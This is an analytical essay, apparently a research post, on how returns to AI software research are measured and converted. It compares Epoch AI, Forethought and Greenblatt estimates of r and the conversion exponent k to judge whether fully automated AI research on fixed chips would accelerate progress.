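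## What kind of efficiency is the output?

Estimating the returns to research requires choosing a measure of output, even when the labour and computing power that went in are known exactly. Most published estimates use one of three kinds of efficiency. Runtime efficiency is how little computation it takes to run a program or model at a given level of performance. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model to that level, and sample efficiency is how little data or experience the model needs to reach it.

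The same change can improve one kind of efficiency and worsen another. Training computation grows roughly with a model's size multiplied by the amount of data, while the computation needed to run the model depends mainly on its size. Suppose developers halve a model's size and make up for the loss by training on four times as much data. The new model takes half as much computation to run but twice as much to train. Runtime efficiency has doubled, training efficiency has halved, and sample efficiency has fallen to a quarter.

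Real networks show the same trade-offs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image-recognition networks until each one matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the method. They split each gain in training efficiency into fewer passes through the training images and less computation per pass:

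| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computation per pass | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38-fold (an increase) | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

The number of training passes is an imperfect measure of sample efficiency, because each pass reuses the same images. Computation per pass is roughly proportional to the computation needed to run the network on one image. GoogLeNet needed one eleventh as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much computation. EfficientNet took less total computation to train than ShuffleNet v2, though each pass took nearly three times as much.

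If research input doubled four times over this period, the 44-fold gain in training efficiency (5.5 doublings) implies an r of 1.4. The twofold reduction in computation per pass implies an r of 0.25, but this understates the return on runtime efficiency, because EfficientNet was not the network that needed the least computation to run. Forethought cites separate OpenAI measurements of the computation needed to run networks. These imply that in image recognition, runtime efficiency happened to improve at nearly the same speed as training efficiency, doubling every 15 months compared with every 16.

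For language models, the available figures are further apart. Forethought cites a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency and 3.6 months for the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a dollar buys at a given performance. With the same growth in research, the second figure would give a return 2.2 times as high as the first. Forethought uses a value between the two, six months, for both. But the second figure is based on price, so it also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Prices can fall much faster than the computation required. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training one image-recognition network 184-fold within a year, while better algorithms had reduced the computation for the same target only 10-fold.

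### Epoch AI's four estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software besides chess, with paper authors as the input:

| Field | Kind of efficiency | Doubling time | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Runtime | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
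| Linear programming | Runtime | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Epoch AI drew a line at r = 1 on its chart of these results but warned that the line "doesn't always have a big qualitative significance", because the chart mixes kinds of efficiency. Runtime efficiency is closest to what the threshold requires. Training fewer or cheaper models does not by itself let more AI researchers run on the same hardware. Estimates for runtime efficiency exist only for solvers, linear programming and chess (where r is 0.83). They range from below one to 3.5, and none concerns the kind of AI that would do the research.

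Each row of the table is based on one growth figure and a prior, the range of values the researchers considered plausible beforehand. Their prior for r had a median of one and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. For computer vision, the growth figure narrowed that to between 0.82 and 2.42. Part of this narrowing comes from assuming that research and software usually grow steadily together. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters a good deal, because the calculation tends to treat slower progress as a sign of diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r.

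The interval for solvers is the only one that lies entirely above one, but its growth figure is the weakest of the four. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a sentence in the abstract of Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), who found that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware. "At least" allows for faster progress, and an "impact" need not be a gain in speed. If the true doubling time were three years, the growth-rate ratio would fall from 4.17 to about 2.8.

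The growth-rate ratio of 1.5 for linear programming comes from a ninefold speed-up over 20 years. Hernandez and Brown describe much faster progress in mixed-integer programming, a closely related method in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. On a collection of 1,892 practical problems, commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such programs designed that test, and it covers a different period. Still, with the same growth in authors, a doubling time of 13 months would raise the linear programming ratio to almost 9.

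In reinforcement learning, the result depends on the score that the system has to reach. Forethought cites doubling times of 10 to 18 months for sample efficiency on Atari video games, depending on the score. Over that range, with the author counts unchanged, the growth-rate ratio would vary from 1.8 to 1.0.

### One score or an average of many

Researchers have measured progress in image recognition in two ways, and the choice can determine which side of the threshold r falls on. Hernandez and Brown looked for the least computation needed to match AlexNet's score, which required the correct label to be among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. The computation required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

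In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted one formula across different levels of performance, using data up to 2022. In simplified form, performance depends on

e^(a·t) · (training computation)^b

where t is the number of years since 2012. A year of better algorithms then helps as much as multiplying the computation by e^(a/b), and efficiency doubles every ln 2 · b/a years. Their estimate was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. OpenAI's 16 months is well inside that interval, so the two results are compatible, but they imply very different returns:

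| Doubling time of training efficiency | Growth-rate ratio, if authors grew by 89% a year |
|---|---|
| 3.55 months (low end of the interval) | 3.7 |
| 9 months (central estimate) | 1.45 |
| 16 months (fixed score) | 0.82 |
| 25.4 months (high end of the interval) | 0.51 |

The third row is only a rough guide, because the number of authors may have grown at a different rate up to 2019. The published interval for r (0.82 to 2.42) assumes nine months, so it leaves out most of this spread.

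Measuring efficiency against a fixed score is easy to understand but sensitive to details of training. AlexNet's original developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, although it had reached 99.6% of its final score after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the newer networks learned at the start of training, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold while barely changing the final scores.

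A fixed score also measures progress on tasks that AI could already do. *GATE* notes that algorithms may reduce the computation needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend what the best systems can do. Averaging over many levels avoids dependence on one old score, but it requires assuming that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computation by the same factor at every level. Erdil and colleagues say that neither approach is completely satisfactory.

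### Gains that grow with scale

The assumption of a constant multiple fits language models poorly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and subtracted the part they thought no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At 2017 computing budgets, they put the gap at about 77-fold.

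So the same invention counts as 3.0, 4.9 or 6.3 doublings of efficiency, depending on where the analyst measures it. If the research behind it doubled the field's total effort three times, r would be 1.0, 1.6 or 2.1, respectively.

Most of the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small and did not depend on scale. Their gains also overlapped. Together, the changes raised efficiency 7.9-fold over the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. An analyst who adds up the doublings claimed in separate papers would therefore overstate r by about half in this case.

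Their reconstruction of progress up to 2023 accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more at larger training budgets, and budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year. Efficiency measured against an LSTM would therefore have kept rising without further discoveries, because developers were buying more computing power. Much of that growth would disappear if the baseline were an early transformer. A return based on the LSTM comparison thus counts some of the gains from hardware as gains from research, and that part would stop growing if the hardware stayed fixed.

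These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the figures for larger budgets are extrapolations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used a larger but still modest budget to compare public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They attribute a 12-fold gain in efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 5.5 doublings, of which better models account for only 1.9. An analyst who left data out of the definition of software would therefore get about a third of the return from the same period, unless the analyst also excluded people who worked on data from the research input.

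### From a chess rating to an efficiency

Many fields record performance as a score, and someone has to convert the score into efficiency. Stockfish's developers have measured how much its rating rises when the program runs faster, and Erdil and colleagues used this to convert a rating gain of ΔR into an efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = e^(ΔR/143)

Doubling speed adds about 99 rating points (143 · ln 2). The program's efficiency growth of 55% a year corresponds to about 63 points a year.

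The return depends directly on that exchange rate. Replacing A by a power of itself, B = A^m, turns Jones's equation into

(1/B)(dB/dt) = mθ · B^(−β/m) · E^λ

λ stays the same and β becomes β/m, so r is multiplied by m. The threshold for acceleration moves by the same factor, so a new scale does not make acceleration any more likely. It misleads only someone who goes on comparing the new r with one.

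If a doubling of speed were worth 82 points instead of 99, every rating gain would represent 1.2 times as many doublings, and the Stockfish return would rise from 0.83 to 1.0. At 120 points per doubling, the return would be 0.68. The number of points per doubling may also vary with the strength of the program. If it falls at higher ratings, the constant of 143 understates recent gains in efficiency, exaggerates the slowdown and makes r too low.

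Using the rating itself as A is a worse mistake than using the wrong power. If R = 143 · ln A, the equation becomes

dR/dt = 143θ · e^(−βR/143) · E^λ

Difficulty now rises exponentially with the rating, which Jones's original form cannot reproduce with any value of β. Percentage growth in a rating also depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A gain of 63 points is 2.1% for a program rated 3,000, but it would be 3.2% if the organisers subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, even though the programs would play no differently. With testing up 23% a year, the growth-rate ratio would be 0.10 on the original scale and 0.15 on the shifted one, compared with 2.1 when output is measured as efficiency.

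Percentage scores have a similar problem. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first gain reduces errors about 500-fold, while the second reduces them by less than half.

### From language-model loss to an efficiency

In November 2026, OpenAI published a long record of another kind of score, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, by loss. A model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

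OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

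A fall in loss is not yet a gain in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown had already suggested a way to convert one into the other: work out how far developers would have to scale up an old model to match a new one. This requires a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training computation rises. A common form is

loss = floor + k · (A · T)^(−s)

T is the computation used in training, and A is training efficiency. Their product is often called effective compute. The floor is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Between two models, effective compute grows by a factor of

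[(old loss − floor) / (new loss − floor)]^(1/s)

The answer depends heavily on the floor and on s, and the three published losses do not determine either. The next table converts the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. In one column s is 0.1, and in the other it is the value that fits an assumed tenfold increase in effective compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. All the values are illustrative.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute if s = 0.1 | Growth if GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was tenfold |
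|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6-fold | 140-fold |
| 0.4 | 33-fold | 250-fold |
| 0.6 | 750-fold | 760-fold |

Fitting s to an earlier pair of models narrows the range greatly, because a higher floor then goes with a larger s, but it requires knowing the effective compute of those models. Borrowing a floor from other research does not work either. The floor Gundlach and colleagues used for their text, 1.9, is about twice GPT-3.5's entire loss on OpenAI's code.

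An analyst could skip the conversion and use 1/loss as the measure of software. With a loss floor of zero and constant training computation, this is equivalent to using A^s, which multiplies r by s. If s were 0.1, a true return of 1.4 would appear as 0.14.

The change in speed needs converting too. If s is constant, the growth rate of effective compute is the yearly fall in loss divided by the product of s and the remaining distance to the floor. That distance has shrunk, so a fall of the same size now represents more growth in effective compute. Between a loss of 0.91 and one of 0.76, a sevenfold increase in the speed at which loss falls means that effective compute grows about 8 times as fast with a floor of zero, 10 times with a floor of 0.4 and 14 times with a floor of 0.6.

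Effective compute also includes the extra computation that OpenAI bought. If effective compute grew 250-fold and training computation grew 25-fold, efficiency grew only 10-fold, which is 3.3 doublings instead of 8. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that much of the break in 2026 may have this kind of explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it already had. If so, dividing progress in 2026 by research growth that year would greatly overstate r, because the research behind the progress began earlier and some of the gain came from chips.

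Comparing losses is also valid only if the models face the same test in the same units. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the code as a whole no better, its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. The change could therefore have hidden a real improvement in that period. Measuring loss per character would remove the problem. Mowshowitz also mentions that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact behind the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

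Changes in training data are harder to correct for. A developer that trains on more code will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. Because their models were trained on different datasets, Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, although this made the results noisier.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost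 three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

For 2023 to 2025, a return calculated from OpenAI's pretraining loss and its whole research staff would be close to zero, although the models plainly improved. Pretraining loss could still give a sensible return on pretraining research alone, if the input counted only the people and computing power devoted to that research.

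Even a correct conversion would yield training efficiency, not runtime efficiency. A developer can lower the loss by building a larger model, which costs more to run. Running costs also depend on how many tokens a model needs to solve a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss data show a break in 2026 while two broader capability indices do not. It is only a hypothesis so far, but such differences would affect runtime efficiency. A model that solves the same problems with half the tokens, at the same cost per token, is twice as efficient to run, whatever its loss.

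## How is efficiency converted into research ability?

Automated research feeds back on itself through the work that the improved AI can do. Most of the studies behind the published returns instead measure how much computation better software saves. To convert that saving into research labour, an analyst needs to know how many times the labour doubles for each doubling of measured efficiency.

When training becomes more efficient, a laboratory can train a smaller model that is as good as the old one, then run more copies of it on the same chips or run each copy faster. Or it can spend as much on training as before and get a more capable model.

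Faster thinking speeds up research more than an equal increase in copies, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought imagines an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. With its usual values (α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6), the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the extra speed makes it another 5.5 times as fast. Matching the gain from speed with copies alone would take about 290 times as many copies. Doubling speed therefore has the same effect as 1/λ, or about 1.7, doublings of the number of copies.

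Capability improvements are harder to quantify. Forethought counts any improvement as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. Forethought acknowledges that this conversion needs "some speculative assumptions".

Training a more capable model also takes time. In one version of Forethought's simulation, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the laboratory gives up one doubling of software to halve the length of training. The pace then doubles after about six doublings of software instead of five. This affects the speed of an acceleration but not whether one happens, and Forethought's overall results barely change.

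### The threshold with a conversion exponent

Call the exchange rate k, the conversion exponent. Research input is then proportional to A^k instead of A, and Jones's equation becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant · A^(kλ − β)

Progress accelerates if kλ is greater than β, which is the same as

k · r > 1

If computing power for experiments is fixed, only labour grows with A^k, and labour has weight α. The condition is then

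k · αλ/β > 1

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, then r is 0.8. If k is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% longer than the last, and after ten doublings progress runs at about a third of its original pace. If k is 2, each doubling takes 73% as long as the last, and after ten doublings progress is about 23 times as fast as at the start. Both cases have the same history of research and efficiency. If k is 2 but chips are fixed and labour has half the weight, the halved weight offsets the higher k, and progress slows exactly as it does when k is 1.

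The next table turns the condition around and gives the r that acceleration requires.

| k | Required r if all research input grows | Required r if chips are fixed (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The computer vision return of 1.4 passes on fixed chips only if k is above about 1.4.

### Greenblatt's 1.1

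Ryan Greenblatt's first value for k was 1.1. Greenblatt based it on a calculation but presented it as a guess, admitting to having no principled way to estimate k.

Greenblatt assumes that making an existing ability cheaper to run is somewhat easier than getting more out of a training budget, and guesses that the effort behind one doubling of training efficiency could instead cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.38. The same chips could then run 2.38 times as many copies. Raising 2.38 to the power of 0.7, to allow for duplicated work, leaves a gain of 1.83. Cheaper models are also smaller and therefore somewhat faster, which adds about 9%. The product is 2.0, so one doubling of efficiency gives one doubling of labour. Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence, and adds 0.1 for research aimed directly at speed or at getting more useful work out of each token.

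The value of k depends almost entirely on the 1.25. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible for this number, which would put k between 0.4 and 1.6 before the final 0.1. Greater capability hardly enters the calculation. One reader objected that the best human researchers seem to be around ten times better than very good ones at choosing and interpreting experiments, although their brains are almost the same, so AI may have a lot of room to improve at this. Greenblatt replied that the argument might raise k to 1.3.

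### Forethought's 2

Forethought estimates the conversion rate from efficiency to research ability at 2. This is between the figures of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, with more weight given to the experiments.

Each of those numbers is the sum of two parts. Doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a model as good as one that used to take twice the computation. Forethought estimates how many times this improvement doubles the useful output from a given amount of running computation, then adds a half. It adds the half because a model trained with twice the computation would normally be about √2 times as large and take about √2 times as much computation to run. Better algorithms give the same improvement without the extra size. Without the half, the estimates are 1.2 for the experiments and 2.0 for the productivity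 studies.

The half follows from standard scaling laws and is fairly safe, but the rest is not. For both numbers, Forethought's footnote links to a shared working document, not to a published study of how much AI research a better-trained model can do. The experiments at least concern neural networks, and Forethought wants to know the effect of extra training. But a toy model doesn't do research, so using the experiments means assuming that the exchange rate on simple tasks also holds for difficult, open-ended ones. The productivity studies cover people, whose work is much closer to research, but they don't show how much training computation a difference between two workers corresponds to. Anyone using that difference to estimate k has to assume that amount too.

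Other guesses that Forethought cites allow a rough check. Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. With λ = 0.6, thinking four times as fast has the same effect as having about ten times as many copies, so copies and speed together multiply research labour by about 10,000. Effective compute therefore doubles 20 times while labour doubles about 13 times, which gives a k of about 0.67 before counting the gain in capability.

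For k to be 2, the gain in capability would have to speed up progress as much as another 100 million-fold increase in copies, which in this model is only about 250-fold. Forethought describes the capability gain as roughly three times the gap between a median expert at an AI company and a top one. In the survey mentioned earlier, AI researchers guessed that closing that gap once, for every researcher, would make progress six times as fast. By that guess, closing it three times over would make progress 216 times as fast, which puts k at 1.96.

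So k = 2 is consistent with the other guesses. This is weak confirmation, because every number in the check is someone's opinion, and the calculation extrapolates from a difference between people to abilities far beyond any person's. If the speed-up were threefold instead of sixfold, k would be about 1.5.

Forethought also made an estimate that ignores capability and counts only the computation needed to run a model. It says a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces that computation by a factor of two to four, which means a k between 0.5 and 1. The lower end applies if the gain comes equally from a smaller model and from less data. Forethought therefore reduces the computer vision return from 1.4 to about 1, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of reducing the computation, such as removing unneeded parts of a trained network or storing results for reuse. It concludes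 that a return above one is still fairly likely. But this estimate omits the reductions for fixed hardware that Forethought makes in its main estimate. Just two of them, for fewer experiments and for the lack of new hardware scales to explore, would lower the range to between 0.4 and 0.8, so Forethought's case for acceleration depends on capability much more than its appendix suggests.

### The same 2 in different units

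After an exchange with Tom Davidson, Greenblatt raised k from 1.1 to about 2. For software that improves 3.5-fold a year, this raises the labour-only return from 0.90 to 1.8.

However, the two researchers count labour differently. Davidson's 2 is a number of doublings of parallel copies. Greenblatt counts labour by speed, so one doubling means the same staff working twice as fast. Greenblatt had already converted the growth in human labour to that scale, which reduced it from twofold to 1.6-fold a year. At Greenblatt's discount of 0.7, two doublings of copies equal only 1.4 doublings of speed. With k = 1.4, the return is about 1.3, still above one but by a much smaller margin.

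The conversion also works in the other direction. Greenblatt's original 1.1 is about 1.6 when restated in copies, which is close to the 1.7 that Forethought took from the small experiments. Much of the apparent disagreement between 1.1 and 2 came from a difference in units.

### When no exchange rate exists

A single k assumes that enough extra copies can always replace a better model. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford applies here too. If no number of weaker researchers could do a task, a model that can do it is worth infinitely many of them, and k is undefined. In practice, the distinction between tasks that weaker models can and can't do may be less sharp. If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 copies will produce one success on average, though something must be able to recognise it.

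Fixed hardware causes a different problem if labour and experiments are poor substitutes. Extra copies then eventually contribute almost nothing, but a more capable researcher could still help by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. No number of extra copies would have the same effect, so a gain in capability can't be converted into an equivalent number of copies when the shortage of chips matters most. An analyst who wants to allow for both capability and scarce experiments therefore can't simply multiply k by the labour-only return. The product is reliable only under the weighted form of research input, in which extra labour is always useful.

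### Counting capability twice

Forethought includes capability in its definition of software. It assumes that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months and that software has doubled every three months, which is six months divided by the exchange rate of 2. Doubling this software doubles research labour by definition, so k is 1 and Forethought's return of 1.2 needs no further conversion.

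Someone who read that capability is worth a factor of 2 and multiplied the 1.2 by it would get 2.4 and expect a much stronger acceleration. (This 2.4 is unrelated to the r of 2.4 in the worked example.) The opposite mistake is to compare a return on training efficiency directly with 1, which implicitly assumes that k is 1.

| Estimate | What one doubling of output means | Number to compare with one |
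|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 1.4 | Half the training computation for the same performance | 1.4 × k, before allowing for fixed chips |
| Greenblatt, 0.90 on fixed chips | The same, for language models | 0.90 × k |
| Forethought, 1.2 on fixed chips | Any gain worth twice as many copies | 1.2 |

If Forethought's estimate were stated in training efficiency, it would be 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. The forecast would be the same, but a reader used to a threshold of one would mistake 0.6 for a prediction that progress slows down.

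The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement sounds. Ten doublings of software as Forethought defines it are a thousandfold gain, but they correspond to five doublings of training efficiency, a 32-fold gain.

### An economy that pays for its own research

The estimates for the US economy need yet another threshold. Erdil and colleagues describe r as central to the long-run behaviour of any growth model that contains Jones's equation, but the threshold for r depends on the rest of the model.

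In Epoch AI's model of a whole economy that reinvests its output, growth has two sources. Part of the output pays for research, which raises productivity. Another part pays for machines and buildings, which raise output directly. Write κ (kappa) for the exponent on capital, meaning the number of times output doubles when capital doubles and nothing else changes. If output doubles, and spending on research and the stock of capital double with it, productivity eventually doubles r times and the extra capital adds κ doublings. The economy gets back r + κ doublings of output for each one it put in, so growth is explosive if

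r + κ > 1

With a κ of about one third, a common value for rich countries, r has to exceed 0.67. The US return of 0.25 is well below that. But if machines took over enough work to raise κ to 0.8, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and 0.25 would be enough. Erdil and colleagues compare the Stockfish return of 0.83 with a threshold of 1. That threshold does not fall in the same way, because a chess program does not earn money to buy its developers more computers. So 0.25 can be above its threshold for explosive growth while 0.83 is below its own, and the system with the higher return is not necessarily closer to accelerating.

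The US figure of 0.25 is awkward to use even in this model because it is a return on spending divided by wages. Wages rise as the economy grows, so doubling output does not pay for twice as many human researchers. The model fits better if output buys machines that run AI researchers at a steady price.

The estimate of r depends on κ. Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth, and Erdil and colleagues list the weights on those inputs among the choices that can bias the result. If capital has grown faster than labour, economists who use a higher κ attribute more of past growth to capital and less to research. They therefore have to re-estimate r when they raise κ, and would usually get a lower value.

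### Spillovers between research fields

Software and hardware research can also speed each other up, because better chips let more AI researchers run, and AI researchers can help design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with many research sectors, in which progress and automation in one make research in the others more productive. The paper finds that this technological feedback loop can offset diminishing returns, and so can a financial loop in which higher output finances more research, as in the model above. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops overcomes the diminishing returns.

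Suppose the amount of AI research labour is the product of software efficiency and chip performance, and the budget for chips is fixed. AI does all the software research, where r is 0.8, and 5% of the chip research, where r is 5, the low end of the published range for hardware. If AI labour doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.8 times and chip performance doubles 0.25 times (5% of 5). Together these double AI labour 1.05 times, so progress accelerates, although it would have slowed down with software improvements alone.

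A little automation in a field with high returns can thus make up for a shortfall in software. The result is fragile in this example, though, because a hardware return of 3 would lower the total to 0.95, and the hardware estimates may well be too high. Chips also have to be manufactured before they can run anything, so this loop would be slower than one made only of software.

Davidson and colleagues run a simulation that they describe as simple and calibrate to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors produces a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Whether growth explodes then depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and a return estimated from past research by people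 gives no information about that speed.

Forethought had already made the qualitative case in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which drew on mathematical work by two of the same researchers, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. It gave the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, improvements in chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. These probabilities are judgements, and they can't be multiplied together because they aren't independent, as all three loops need AI that can do the work. They also don't cover every route to acceleration, since the two-field example shows that loops too weak to sustain it alone can be strong enough together.

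Spillovers from other fields can also make a published return overstate the return to automating one field alone. If research in the fields around computer vision grew as fast as computer vision research and supplied a third of computer vision's past gains, automating computer vision alone would have a return of 0.96 instead of 1.44, which is just below one even before accounting for fixed chips.

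## Can the published figures be put on one scale?

Comparing estimates of returns requires choosing a common target and converting each figure to it. The question behind most of this work is whether progress would speed up if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The natural target is therefore the number of times research-equivalent software doubles when research labour doubles and computing power stays the same. Research-equivalent software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Progress accelerates if this return is above one, with no further conversion needed.

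This target covers more than some models do. Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. Ord treats this efficiency-only model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues argue that a proper estimate would include both training and runtime efficiency, whereas the existing estimates for AI research use training efficiency alone.

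### Forethought's conversion from 1.4 to 1.2

The most explicit conversion to this target comes from Forethought. It starts from the computer vision return of Erdil and colleagues and makes five adjustments:

| Step | Reason | Adjustment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training efficiency gained per doubling of researchers | None | 1.4 |
| Capability | Efficient training also gives better models, which help more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
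| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools improve a model after its main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiments | Computing power for experiments would stop growing | Down by a quarter | 3 |
| Hardware scale | Researchers would no longer reach new scales with easy improvements to find | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Worsening returns | Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

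Forethought then allows for a threefold error in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It spreads probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of a return above one is 58%.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments offset each other. The two upward adjustments together multiply the return by 2.9, and the three downward ones together divide it by 3.4. The factor of three is also a judgement, roughly what would follow if the starting figure and the five adjustments were each independently wrong by a factor of 1.6. At least one of the adjustments could be wrong by more than that.

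### Testing the steps

Small machine-learning experiments give an exchange rate for capability of 1.7. Using that value instead of 2 would make the final return 1.0. So even if every other step is right, a return above one depends on giving some weight to the studies of human productivity.

The post-training factor of 1.45 is a guess. It agrees with another of Forethought's guesses, that post-training shortens the doubling time of training efficiency from 8 or 9 months to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions an informal figure from Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training improves efficiency threefold each year. If pretraining also contributes a threefold gain each year, the factor should be 2 and the final return about 1.6.

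However, anyone who adds post-training to the output also has to add the people who work on it to the input. Suppose 100 researchers work on pretraining and 5 on post-training, and the first group grows 1.6-fold a year while the second grows threefold. After three years the combined staff has doubled 2.4 times, while the pretraining group alone has doubled 2.0 times. The faster growth in input lowers the factor from 1.45 to about 1.24 and reduces the final return to 1.0.

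Forethought's reduction for experiments, from 4 to 3, is the hardest to defend. Its own simulation weights labour and computing power equally. If labour grows 1.6-fold a year and computing power fourfold, labour supplies only a quarter of the growth in research input, so holding computing power fixed reduces the return from 4 to about 1.0.

Those growth rates are Greenblatt's guesses for recent language-model laboratories, so 1.0 is not a corrected figure for computer vision. The vision estimate is based on the number of authors, which grew by 89% a year, and has no matching series for their computing power. With the two weighted equally, cutting the return from 4 to 3 would be right if computing power grew by only 24% a year, which is hard to believe for deep learning between 2012 and 2022. If it grew as fast as the number of authors, the return should fall to 2.

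Forethought gives two reasons for a smaller cut. First, the most important experiments use about as much computing power as the largest models, and the number of those experiments has not risen because the models have grown along with the hardware. Second, post-training research depends less on experiments. If only large experiments mattered and their number never changed, no cut would be needed and the return would stay at 4. A figure of 3 is a compromise that strongly favours this view, since at the laboratories' growth rates it requires large experiments to have about nine tenths of the total weight given to experiments.

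*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found that labour also substitutes poorly for large experiments. If that is right, no single multiplier can describe the return to software research when the number of chips is fixed.

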